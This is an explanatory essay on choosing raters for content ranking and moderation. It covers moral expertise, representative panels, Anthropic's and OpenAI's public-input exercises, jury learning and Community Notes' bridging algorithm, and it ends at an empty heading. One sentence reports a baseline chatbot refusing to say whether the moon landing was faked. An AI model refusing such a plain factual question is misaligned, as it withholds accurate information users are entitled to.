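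In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), Horvath and Wiegmann tested specialists in moral philosophy and lay people for five biases. Whether outcomes were described as deaths or as lives saved swayed both groups. A simpler change of wording, from saving swimmers to killing a fisherman, had a clear effect only on lay people. The philosophers may have had an advantage in that case, but Horvath and Wiegmann conceded in reply to a reader that the difference would not be statistically significant after correcting for testing several effects at once. They found almost no sign of another bias that an earlier study had reported in both groups. Personality also seems to influence experts. *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* reports that extraversion predicted views on free will even among people who had shown their expertise on a validated test.

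These experiments are good evidence against treating a philosophy degree as a qualification for rating moral content, but weaker evidence against Rawls's competent judges. Rawls excluded hypothetical cases and preferred ordinary ones, and spending a minute or two on the trolley problem is very different from inquiring carefully into a real dispute. A stable judge could also be consistently wrong. Schwitzgebel and Cushman still suspect that some very high level of expertise would protect people, although they have found no evidence that it does.

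An operator can reduce the harm from order effects without finding better raters, by showing each rater the items in a different random order. Harm from the wording of the question is harder to reduce, because every rater normally answers the same question.

Experience of the actual task might help more than academic training. Vecchi, Falk and colleagues (2025), in *PerspectiveMod*, asked five people with experience of online moderation, and a larger group of trained crowdworkers, whether 225 comments from online debates needed a moderator to step in. Recruiting the five took nine months. They tended to flag fewer comments, each under 30%, while some crowdworkers flagged up to 90%. But the five hardly agreed on which comments to flag, scoring 0.055 on a standard measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Crowdworkers' scores ranged from −0.095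 to 0.221, depending on the batch.

The moderators came from quite different forums, and they could step in to improve a discussion as well as to enforce rules. Vecchi and colleagues regard much of the disagreement as legitimate. Still, an operator that hired one of these moderators as its expert would have got very different flags than if it had hired another.

### People exposed to a harm as its experts

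Expertise can come from experience as well as from training. Someone who has been stalked may recognise a photograph of a front door as a threat when others would see only a picture of a house. A person who has often heard a coded insult knows what it means and can usually tell when friends are using it as a joke. When raters must judge what a message means to the person who receives it, those who have received such messages have evidence that others lack.

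Mill's test supports this view, because he wanted judges who know both of the things they compare. So does Rawls's fourth condition for a competent judge, which treats direct experience of an interest as a qualification. Feminist philosophers developed a more general version called standpoint theory, which holds that people in less powerful positions can often see things that the powerful miss, partly because they have to understand the lives of the powerful as well as their own. A domestic worker may know much more about her employer's life than the employer knows about hers. Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, argues that this advantage depends on what someone's position has allowed them to learn and on what they have made of it.

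Selecting women to judge harassment of women, without asking about their experience, would include many who have never faced that kind of harassment and leave out some men who have. It would also come close to what Rawls objected to, unless there was evidence that being a woman was connected with relevant knowledge. An operator could avoid this by asking about relevant experience and testing whether raters who have it recognise threats or insults that others miss. Whether specialised rater pools change a trained system's output is a separate empirical question.

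People who have suffered abuse can explain what a message means and how much it hurts, but deciding whether the operator should hide it also requires weighing the interests of its writer and of other readers, and their experience gives them no special insight into those. Victims may also have a stake in the outcome, which seems to conflict with Rawls's rule against judges who stand to gain. But people who have never faced abuse may have a stake too, since they benefit from looser rules without suffering the abuse those rules allow. Excluding everyone with an interest would often leave only people who know little about the problem.

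### Who certifies the judges?

If competent judges should decide, somebody has to decide who is competent. That person's competence can be questioned in the same way, and so on without end. Hume raised this problem and thought it was less serious than it looks. People who disagree about a poem can still agree that a prejudiced or inattentive critic is a bad one, and whether a particular critic is prejudiced is a question of fact that they can investigate like any other.

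This is a reasonable reply, but Hume's essay shows its limits. He requires judges to be free from prejudice, yet he dismisses the Quran as "wild and absurd" and assumes that peasants have poor taste. He presumably thought he met his own standard. An operator's staff could make the same mistake when they assess applicants who are unlike them.

A judge's track record is more convincing than anyone's opinion of the judge. Hume tells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a barrel. One notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and people laugh at both until someone empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather strap. Forecasters and fact-checkers can sometimes build a track record because events or documents eventually show who was right. There may never be such proof of whether a post was worth reading. Hume's test for literature was whether people still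 admired it after centuries, which is no use for ranking posts that most people will forget within a week.

An operator could instead test applicants on settled cases, where nearly everyone who looks into the question agrees on the answer. This would catch careless raters. But Hume observed that strong flavours are a poor test of a good palate. Similarly, raters who can all spot an obvious scam may differ on whether an article is misleading. The operator would have to decide the answers to most such cases itself before using them in the test, and the more of them it used, the more it would select for raters who agree with it.

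Fixing the qualifications in advance, as Rawls did, at least prevents an operator from dropping raters because it dislikes their verdicts. It also lets outsiders debate the criteria before anyone knows what results they will produce. But a sensible-looking qualification may not work. Before 2012, a doctorate in ethics would have seemed a good sign that someone's moral judgments were stable. Horvath and Wiegmann suggest a more modest approach to expertise, in which experiments show that a group is better at resisting a particular bias under particular conditions. Operators could likewise require evidence of skill at each kind of question instead of approving a rater for everything.

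Hume's answer to the regress works only where one judge is better than another, and he accepted that this isn't always so. He thought a reader might prefer the love poet Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and the historian Tacitus at fifty, without being mistaken at any age. He called some differences between people, and between the customs of different countries, "entirely blameless on both sides". A ranking system still has to put something first in these cases, and if all its judges are fifty, its younger users will get rankings that reflect the tastes of fifty-year-olds.

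## The case for a representative sample

Even if the fifty-year-old judges had excellent taste, younger users could object that nobody had asked them, and finding better judges wouldn't answer that objection. On this view, the people who live with a ranking have a right to shape it, so the panel should be a fair sample of them.

### Political equality and the lottery

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, bases this right on the idea that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. He cites the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued in 2004 that an AI's programmers have no automatic claim to more votes than others on its design. The same argument could also apply to the staff who set the weights in a news feed.

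In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund argues that expertise on a question doesn't give someone the right to decide it for other people, and that reasonable people will dispute any list of the wisest. But he also thinks a procedure should tend to do better than chance, as a jury does, because even a coin toss treats everyone equally. If he is right, a perfectly representative panel of careless raters would have little authority.

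A billion users can't all rate every post, so the operator has to choose some users as raters, and drawing lots gives each user the same chance of being chosen. Alexander Guerrero's *Against Elections* (2014) proposes choosing legislators this way. Guerrero argues that voters know too little about their representatives' work to hold them to account, which lets powerful interests capture the representatives. People chosen by lot have no campaign donors to repay. Similarly, an advertiser or a political party would find it hard to win over a platform's raters in advance if it didn't know who they would be. Unlike most raters, though, Guerrero's legislators would hear from experts before deciding.

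Users who aren't drawn for the panel have no influence on it and can't vote its members out. Coyne, who would grant authority to a random group but not to a lone rater, compares such a group to a "mini-legislature". He also suggests that people who lose a majority vote have more reason to accept the result if they have a chance of winning others. That may hold for a user with mixed tastes whose feed contains thousands of posts, but much less so for a small minority that loses on nearly every post. Coyne notes that such groups may need more influence than their numbers would give them.

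Coyne would even give the public a say on some questions that have factual answers, such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. He accepts that the election had a factual winner, but thinks that refusing to answer raises questions of democratic legitimacy. This case is uncomfortable because a majority might want the chatbot to keep quiet about something true. A ranking system could perhaps have a representative panel decide how prominent election news should be and fact-checkers decide which stories are accurate.

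### Himmelreich's objections

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes calls to involve more people in more decisions about AI. He argues that wider participation meets no real demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions, and uses resources in ways that lead to injustice. He also argues that it overlooks moral problems the public doesn't notice and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompted these calls. He would rather make existing administrative bodies more democratic.

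Whether a ranking needs democratic legitimacy seems to depend on how much power the operator has. A hiking club that ranks trails on its website doesn't owe the public a vote, but a company that decides which news reaches half a country has great power over people who can't easily leave. Existing institutions can regulate such a company, but a parliament can't judge individual posts, and many people wouldn't want it to. An international platform also has users in many countries, and no single parliament answers to all of them.

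The objection about resources applies more to open consultations, which favour people with free time, than to a sample, because an operator can draw a few hundred names and pay those people for their work.

Moral short-sightedness is harder to deal with. A representative sample of users will share their blind spots, including indifference to people who never use the system. Himmelreich also has a point about remedies. If a ranking has ruined someone's business, a better panel may prevent the next case, but it won't compensate the owner.

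Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, identify eight arguments for scepticism about democratising AI that they consider plausible at first but mistaken. They accept that it may have drawbacks, and conclude only that people shouldn't dismiss it too early.

### Four fair samples for one island

Before drawing a sample, the operator has to decide whom it should represent. The chapter *Whose?* in a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences distinguishes a system's direct users, other people its decisions affect, its designers, and society in general. It warns that considering only the users can hide harm to everyone else. In *Recommending With, Not For*, Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025) also count the creators of recommended items and the people those items are about. They want these groups to help design the system,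 a much larger role than rating its output.

The choice of which population to sample can change the ranking even if the sampling is perfect. Suppose a travel app ranks the beaches on a small island. It has 100,000 users, of whom 85,000 are foreign tourists, 10,000 are visitors from the country's mainland and 5,000 are islanders. Another 90,000 islanders don't use the app but share their roads and beaches with people who do. The country has 5 million citizens, including all the islanders. Next year the company will launch the app in a second foreign country, where it expects 100,000 new users.

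One of the beaches is a quiet cove. It would get a high rating from 80% of the current foreign tourists, 60% of mainlanders, 20% of islanders and 30% of the new tourists, who mostly want beaches with cafés and toilets. The main town beach would get a high rating from 55% of every group, or 110 raters on a panel of 200. These invented figures produce four different panels:

| Target population | Current foreign tourists | Mainlanders | Islanders | New tourists | High ratings for the cove |
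|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current users | 170 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 150 |
| Citizens | 0 | 196 | 4 | 0 | 118 |
| Current users and all islanders | 89 | 11 | 100 | 0 | 98 |
| Current and expected users | 85 | 10 | 5 | 100 | 105 |

The cove ranks above the town beach if the panel represents current users or citizens, and below it if the panel represents either of the other populations.

Current users are the easiest to find, and they know the app. Citizens elect the government that would regulate it, but most of them may never visit the island. Including all the islanders fits the argument from political equality best, because they have to live with the crowds. But a family whose road is blocked every summer has more at stake than a tourist who stays for an afternoon, and counting them equally is a further choice. Who is affected also depends partly on the result, since the cove's neighbours have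 little to worry about if the app ranks it last.

People who haven't joined yet are even harder to include. The company can only guess who they will be, and its ranking affects who joins. If the app hides the beaches that families like, fewer families will join, and a later sample of users will make it look as if hardly anyone wanted those beaches.

Baum uses the term *standing* for the question of whose views count. He points out that elections exclude children, although about a quarter of the world's population is under 15, and that future generations could vastly outnumber everyone alive today. Someone would have to choose who speaks for them. A vote can't settle who has standing, because someone must first decide who can vote. In the United States, for example, women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

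### Measuring opinions and combining them

The operator must also decide how to find out what each person thinks, which Baum calls *measurement*. People's views are often inconsistent. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learned from her driving would speed, while one that learned from her answers to a questionnaire would save energy. Either car arguably follows her real views. He also cites a review of 41 studies that estimated how much people discount future gains and losses. The estimated rates ranged from −6% to infinity, and much of the variation seems to come from how the researchers measured them.

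In the island example, an islander might love the cove but not want the app to send anyone there. That islander could answer yes to "Would you enjoy this beach?" and no to "Should we recommend this beach?"

The last of Baum's three choices is *aggregation*. Suppose one rater ranks three posts A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no order agrees with every majority. The operator could consider how strongly each person feels, but then it needs a way to compare that strength between people. It also has to decide whether people who take part more often should count for more. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it, and a vocal minority taught it to be obscene. One vote per person might have prevented this, but strict equality can also let the majority override minorities.

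People may also try to change the result by changing who counts. Baum discusses this problem for society as a whole in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*. On a platform, this can be as easy as opening extra accounts if the operator samples accounts without checking who owns them.

Baum concludes that designers can't avoid ethical decisions by deferring to society, because society has no single view. At most, deferring lets them impose less of their own view. This weakens the argument from political equality but doesn't seem to defeat it. An operator that chooses the population, the question and the voting rule still leaves thousands of particular judgments to other people, and it can publish those three choices for outsiders to criticise. Baum also acknowledges that a designer who ignores public opinion and tries to maximise welfare still has to decide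 whose welfare counts.

### Facebook's community reviewers

In December 2019, Facebook announced a trial in the United States that used a sample of ordinary people to help check facts. Silverman, in *Helping Fact-Checkers Identify False Claims Faster*, explains that an algorithm would pick out suspicious posts, for instance because commenters had expressed disbelief. Paid reviewers would then identify the main claim and look for sources that supported or contradicted it. If a post reported a celebrity's death, they might find that the celebrity was due to perform that evening.

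The contractor Appen recruited the reviewers to match Facebook's American users by age, gender, ethnicity and geography, according to Axios' *Facebook adding part-time fact-checking contractors*. Facebook didn't look for expertise because it wanted reviewers to find the sources an average user would. It didn't say how many people it was hiring. Poynter (2019) adds that several reviewers would look at each post, and that reviewers had to pass a background check and meet other requirements that Facebook didn't specify.

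The polling company YouGov ran parallel surveys of Facebook users and potential reviewers. It found that Appen's criteria produced a pool representative of American users, including in political ideology, and that the reviewers' judgments matched what most users would conclude. The second finding is more useful, because people can match a population's demographics and politics and still judge differently. But YouGov reached both conclusions before the trial began, so they couldn't show who would stay in the job or how they would judge real posts over time. Facebook did promise to keep auditing the group.

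Professional fact-checkers could use the reviewers' collective assessment to choose which posts to check first, but the fact-checkers made the final ruling. In Coyne's terms, the reviewers supplied evidence, and Facebook's claim that they were representative didn't give them authority. Facebook kept control of the arrangement. In January 2025, its parent company, Meta, announced that it would end professional fact-checking in the United States, which meant fact-checkers there would no longer make the final ruling either.

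Facebook had consulted several academics about the trial, including David Rand and Joshua Tucker. Rand later co-wrote *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, and Tucker later co-wrote *Moderating with the Mob*, which reached a quite different and less favourable conclusion about lay fact-checkers.

### Public input at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have asked samples of the public about general rules as well as particular outputs. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked 1,002 American adults what rules an AI chatbot should follow. They chose the sample to be representative by age, gender, income and geography, but excluded people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family and friends, because pilot tests without this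 filter had produced poor data. The target population was therefore closer to Americans who already knew something about the technology than to all American adults.

Participants used Polis, an online tool for voting on short statements and proposing new ones. The researchers wrote 21 statements to start the process, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements of their own. The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable proposals from these submissions, leaving 275.

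The software divided participants into two groups by how they voted. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with it. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, the score was 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, just below the eventual cut-off of 0.723. Suppose instead that the larger group made up 65% of participants, and that 95% of it agreed but only 40% of the smaller group did. About 76% of all participants would support the statement, but it would score only 0.38 and fail.

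*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this process as a kind of majority rule. That is only partly fair, because the scoring gave the smaller group something close to a veto, though it didn't protect minorities that the software failed to identify as a group. The researchers set the cut-off so that the public constitution would have 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's.

The two constitutions shared about half their concepts. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, and the two models did about equally well in language and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence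 that it was real, while the other refused to answer.

On political opinion surveys, however, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often, in keeping with the public's wish for impartiality. Rules chosen by a representative group can evidently make a system's answers less representative of that group.

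The experiment didn't directly measure how well the models followed their constitutions, as *C3AI* (2025) also notes. Participants also didn't say what should happen when two principles conflict, so the model had to resolve such conflicts itself. Anthropic and its partner controlled the process throughout, and these were research models. According to Anthropic's model card for Claude 3 (2024), the company later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its commercial models.

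Participants mostly agreed with one another, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people who agree on a principle may disagree about how to apply it. Nearly everyone can support "AI should be respectful", but a panel that rates actual posts will probably disagree more.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. All of them could read English, so the sample excluded most of the world's population. Each participant read 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's written rules for how its models should behave.

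Participants agreed with this model about 80% of the time. The figure is hard to interpret because the Spec leaves room for different readings and OpenAI had already trained the model on human preference data. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others, and set others aside on principle or because they weren't feasible. OpenAI was less willing to change its higher-level rules, explaining that participants had judged individual answers without having to weigh wider risks, such as large-scale political persuasion. This is a reasonable objection to following survey answers directly, but OpenAI could have described those risks to the participants and asked again.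 It also didn't check the final proposals with them, and it acknowledged that it might have misinterpreted their views.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in collective alignment to gather public feedback. Participants would then provide evidence, and would have far less power than the members of Coyne's mini-legislature. The 2025 exercise focused on preferences participants shared, and left most of their disagreements for future research. OpenAI accepted that on some questions no single default will satisfy everyone, and suggested that future versions might offer several defaults reflecting different perspectives.

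## The case against any single panel

Suppose 60% of a video app's users would, after some thought, prefer documentaries, and 40% would prefer comedy. A perfectly representative panel that decides by majority puts documentaries first for everyone, so the other 40% get the wrong order every day. Better raters can't fix this, because the raters haven't made a mistake. An operator that offers several defaults, as OpenAI suggested, no longer needs one panel to speak for everybody.

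The operator could instead train each user's ranking on that user's own reflective judgments. But some decisions, such as whether to delete a comment, have to be the same for everyone. For these, the operator could choose different raters for different questions, or act only when people who usually disagree give the same answer.

### Each user as a panel of one

Users who judge their own feeds are always representative, since each user is the entire target population for that feed. The operator only has to find out what each user would want on reflection, without finding experts or choosing raters by lot. What users would want on reflection often differs from what they click.

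In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built recommenders based on either people's actual preferences or their ideal ones, and tested them on 6,488 participants. The ideal-preference recommendations got somewhat fewer clicks, but people felt better off and were more likely to think their time was well spent. These benefits are self-reported, though participants are probably the only people who could report them.

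*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) compares feeds that young adults arranged for themselves with the order that would have maximised engagement. Their feeds had less in common with that order than random feeds did. The participants therefore seem to have been avoiding some of what drives engagement, since indifference to it should have produced feeds about as close to that order as random ones. This may be partly because the engagement order gave little priority to trustworthiness near the top.

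Judging posts one at a time takes a lot of effort. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) lets users state general priorities instead. It uses 19 values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. The language model GPT-4o scores how strongly each post in a user's Twitter feed expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The user gives every value a weight between −1 and 1, and the system multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results. If a user sets caring to 1, wealth to −0.5 and everything else to 0, a post that scores 4 on caring and 2 on wealth gets 4 × 1 + 2 × (−0.5) = 3. A post that scores 2 on caring and 6 on wealth gets −1 and appears lower in the feed.

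In March 2025, 141 people compared two unlabelled versions of their own feed, one in Twitter's order and one ranked by a value that mattered to them. They correctly identified the value-ranked version in 76.1% of trials, against 50% for guessing. In July, 250 people set the weights themselves. Those who changed one value recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, and those who changed several did so 61.5% of the time. For the 47 people who could adjust all 19 values, the new order was almost unrelated to Twitter's, with an average correlation of 0.06 on a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order).

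People can recognise a feed without liking it, and each person used the system in a single session. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) gives some reason for doubt. It compares feeds based on users' own written descriptions of what they wanted with feeds based on an interview. Participants overwhelmingly approved the further preferences that the interviews brought out, but didn't prefer the resulting feeds. One problem was that the interviews collected many preferences without establishing which mattered most, so a short description with clear priorities could work better. The researchers have since added a step in which users rank their preferences.

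The judgments in these experiments were far less considered than the five-hour ones Ought had in mind. A slider setting is a fairly quick statement of a person's general values. Even if a user spent hours judging a dozen posts, the predictor would still have to use patterns from other users to predict that user's judgments of the remaining posts, so even a personal ranking can depend heavily on other people's judgments.

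Someone also has to design the parts that users don't touch. In Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' system, posts with equal scores stay in Twitter's order, so a user who leaves every slider at zero gets Twitter's ordinary feed. GPT-4o scores posts for how caring they are. On a test set of 4,562 posts, its scores differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, slightly less than a single human rater's did (1.07). But a user who disagrees with the average person about what counts as caring can't use the sliders to change how posts are scored.

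### Harm to people outside the feed

A user can be happy with a ranking that hurts someone else. Even if the island travel app gave every tourist a personal ranking of beaches, cars would still block the islanders' roads.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) looked for this kind of harm in political content. They recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. From these answers, the researchers built each person a third feed of the ten tweets that person valued most.

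Twitter's ranking selected angrier, more partisan and more hostile tweets than the chronological feed did, and participants valued its political tweets less. A feed based on each participant's stated preferences was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's. But almost all of the decline in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and almost all of the decline in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed.

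The participants may have wanted to read civil opponents but not found any. Each had only about twenty tweets to choose from, and Twitter had picked half of them for engagement. Milli and colleagues also tried a variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets. Ties were common because participants could only answer yes, no or indifferent. The variant greatly reduced hostility towards the other side without showing people more tweets from their own. It seems an easy improvement, since it never replaces a tweet with one the user rated lower, but it can't remove a hostile tweet that a user prefers to everything else.

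Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest a firmer limit: users could raise or lower a value in their feeds only within a certain range of what the rest of the population sees. Nobody could then mute an opposing value completely. But somebody would have to choose the range, and users who reached the limit would still be subject to other people's preferences.

### A different jury for each question

Some decisions can't be personal, because a forum either deletes a comment or leaves it up. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, criticise the usual way of making such decisions. Several raters label each comment, the operator takes the majority's answer, and the predictor learns only that. Minority opinions disappear before training starts. Jury learning keeps the raters separate:

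1. The operator collects ratings along with information about each rater, such as gender, race and political affiliation.
2. A model learns to predict how each individual rater would judge a new comment, based on its text, the rater's groups and the rater's own past ratings.
3. The operator declares who should sit on the jury. It might ask for six men and six women, or reserve half the seats for women when a comment is about sexual harassment.
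4. The system draws twelve raters at random who fit the description, predicts each one's rating and takes the average. It does this for 100 juries.
5. The median of the 100 averages becomes the verdict. The system also shows how many of the juries would have decided differently.

Drawing a new jury repeatedly protects the verdict from an unusual set of jurors and from large errors about a few raters, but not from errors that affect most raters.

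Gordon and colleagues tested the method on a dataset of 107,620 social media comments and 17,280 raters, each of whom had rated at least 20 comments for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 4. The model's predictions of individual raters' answers were off by 0.61 points on average. A conventional model, which makes the same prediction for everyone, was off by 0.90, and a version given only the groups each rater belonged to was off by 0.81. People in the same group evidently disagree a good deal, and about 20 ratings per person are enough to learn something about how they differ. Evans and colleagues had much less data.

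The conventional model was also much less accurate for Black raters (an error of 1.12) than for Asian raters (0.83). Jury learning reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.62.

Replacing one juror can reverse the verdict in a close case. Suppose a comment counts as toxic if the jury's average rating is at least 1, and that older raters would give it 1.5 on average and younger raters 0.8. A jury of nine younger and three older raters averages 0.975, so the comment stays up. Replacing one younger juror with an older one raises the average to about 1.03, and the comment comes down. The system can search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict, so the operator can see how much the verdict depends on its choice of jury.

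The researchers recruited 18 moderators, most of whom worked on the chat platform Discord, to see what juries people would choose. Each designed a twelve-person jury for an imaginary platform after seeing sample comments. The 16 juries that the researchers could analyse had 2.9 times the original dataset's share of non-white raters and 31.5 times its share of non-binary raters. Most moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and most prioritised groups that the sample comments targeted.

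Replacing the conventional model with one of these juries changed an average of 14% of decisions about whether a comment was toxic. The changes mostly affected divisive comments. Two randomly chosen raters disagreed 46.4% of the time about the comments whose verdicts changed and 37.2% of the time about the others.

The 14% doesn't measure the effect of jury composition alone. Jury learning also predicts ratings more accurately than the conventional model when both predict the same raters, so some verdicts would probably have changed whichever juries the moderators chose. A comparison with a jury that mirrored the dataset, using the same model, would have separated the two effects. The study also can't show that the new decisions were better, because its only standard of correctness is the raters' judgments.

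Jury learning makes the choice of raters explicit, but someone still has to make that choice. Gordon and colleagues accept that an operator could deliberately exclude a relevant group, and that racist jurors would produce a racist model. Like Coyne, they worry that platforms will use the jury to avoid blame for decisions the platforms control. They recommend that operators publish each jury's composition, let the people affected challenge it, and give the public a version of the tool for trying other juries.

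These remedies would expose an unreasonable jury, but they wouldn't settle which of several reasonable juries to use. All 18 moderators were under 35, and older moderators, or moderators of quite different forums, might have had different ideas about who belongs on a jury. The operator's options also depend on what the dataset records about the raters. If it doesn't record religion, the operator can't reserve seats for Muslims. Recording more creates a privacy risk, since a leak could reveal details such as a rater's sexual orientation.

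The jurors are also only predictions of real people. Someone who rated 20 comments for a small fee may have millions of votes predicted for them on subjects they have never considered, and those votes can't change in response to another juror's argument.

### How Community Notes finds agreement

With jury learning, the operator decides which groups should have a voice. A bridging system ranks an item higher when people who usually disagree with each other approve of it, so the operator doesn't have to name any groups.

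The best-known example is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter, which began in January 2021 as Birdwatch. Contributors write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context, and other contributors rate whether each note is helpful. If a note scores highly enough, everyone who sees the post also sees the note.

At first, at least 84% of a note's ratings had to be favourable. A rule like this favours whichever side turns up in larger numbers, and organised groups can exploit it. In March 2022 Twitter replaced it with an algorithm that Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) describe in *Birdwatch*. The algorithm predicts how rater u will rate note n, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

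predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- μ is the overall mean, which reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- iᵤ is the rater intercept, which is higher for a generous rater.
- iₙ is the note intercept, which is higher for a note that people like more than the other terms would predict.
- fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoint factors of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash.

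The algorithm starts with no information about what the viewpoints are. It adjusts all these numbers until its predictions fit the known ratings as closely as possible, and raters who tend to approve of the same notes end up with similar factors. If the biggest division among raters is between left and right, fᵤ will roughly measure how far left or right each rater is.

The note's score is iₙ alone. When only the left likes a note, fᵤ × fₙ can account for both the left's approval and the right's disapproval, so iₙ stays low. When both sides like it, any value of fₙ that raises the prediction for one side lowers it for the other, so the predictions can fit the ratings only if iₙ is high.

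Here is a small example with invented numbers. Every left-wing rater has a factor of −1 and every right-wing rater has a factor of 1. All raters are equally generous, so iᵤ is 0, and μ is 0.3. The best fit makes the prediction for each side equal to the share of that side who found the note helpful:

left approval = 0.3 + iₙ − fₙ

right approval = 0.3 + iₙ + fₙ

Adding the two equations removes fₙ and leaves iₙ = (left approval + right approval) / 2 − 0.3. Three notes with 20 ratings each might come out like this:

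| | Left-wing raters who approve | Right-wing raters who approve | Overall approval | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 18 of 18 | 0 of 2 | 90% | 0.20 |
| Note B | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 0.50 |
| Note C | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 65% | 0.35 |

In the 2022 version, a note needed an intercept of at least 0.40 to appear under a tweet. Only note B qualifies, whereas only note A would have passed the old 84% rule. Another hundred left-wing supporters wouldn't help note A, because every left-wing rater already approves of it.

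The real algorithm also penalises large values, which would lower these scores slightly without changing the results. The penalty is five times as heavy for the intercepts as for the factors, which matters most when only one side has rated a note. If 20 left-wing raters all like a note and no right-wing rater has seen it, the note could be good or merely left-wing. Because of the penalties, the algorithm attributes five-sixths of the unexplained approval to viewpoint and only a sixth to the note's quality, so the note doesn't appear.

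Wojcik and colleagues, all Twitter employees, surveyed the site's users to test the new method. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by the new method were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the old rule, the reduction was 22%. Republicans found the new method's choices more helpful than the alternatives by about 10 percentage points, and Democrats by about 3.

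Twitter used the December survey to choose between algorithms, so the winning algorithm's results may have been partly luck. Another survey in April 2022 found a reduction of 26%, though it included some notes that scored too low to appear on Twitter. Nearly 80% of Democrats found the algorithm's notes helpful, but only about half of Republicans did. Bridging seems to have narrowed the gap between the parties but not closed it.

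In *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) conclude from contributors' ratings that Twitter's switch to counting agreement across viewpoints reduced polarisation. Twitter had announced the change publicly and in a banner on the rating page, so contributors knew about it, and some may have rated differently as a result.

### Who rates the notes

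A bridging algorithm can only find agreement among the people who take part. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), which covers the programme's first four years, finds that a small number of contributors do a large share of the work. Contributors also mostly stick to one language. Agreement between people who disagree about American politics may not mean much to readers elsewhere.

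*Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026), which uses data up to December 2025, links this concentration of activity to unstable results. Because the algorithm fits all the ratings together, contributors who rate many notes also have a large influence on which viewpoints it detects.

The 2022 algorithm also filtered its own raters. After scoring the notes once, it dropped anyone whose early ratings had matched the result less than 66% of the time, along with people who had written too many poorly rated notes. It then scored everything again without them. This removed about half the raters. The filter was meant to exclude careless or malicious people, but it could also exclude someone who was right when most others were wrong.

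*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested the Community Notes algorithm on simulated raters and notes. The algorithm suppressed a substantial fraction of the truly helpful notes, and its results depended heavily on how the raters behaved. Simulation is a good way to count these errors because nobody can be sure which real notes deserve to appear, but the exact size of the problem depends on how realistic the simulated raters are.

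Results also depend on which division the algorithm finds. The 2022 version described each person's viewpoint with a single number, partly because a second one hardly improved its predictions. But a division that has little effect on average accuracy can matter a great deal to a small group. Suppose a religious minority makes up 10% of raters on the left and 10% on the right, and they all object to a note that everyone else approves. Approval is then 90% on both sides, so the note's intercept in the earlier example would be 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.60, easily high enough for the note to appear. A bridging system protects people on either side of the main division, but it may do nothing for a minority spread across both sides.

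*Beyond Community Notes* (2025) describes other ways to choose notes. An operator could sort contributors into sides by the accounts they follow, or it could replace bridging with editors or a jury of users. The operator makes this choice, just as it chooses the seats in jury learning. It also still decides whether a note breaks its content rules.

### Notes that never appear

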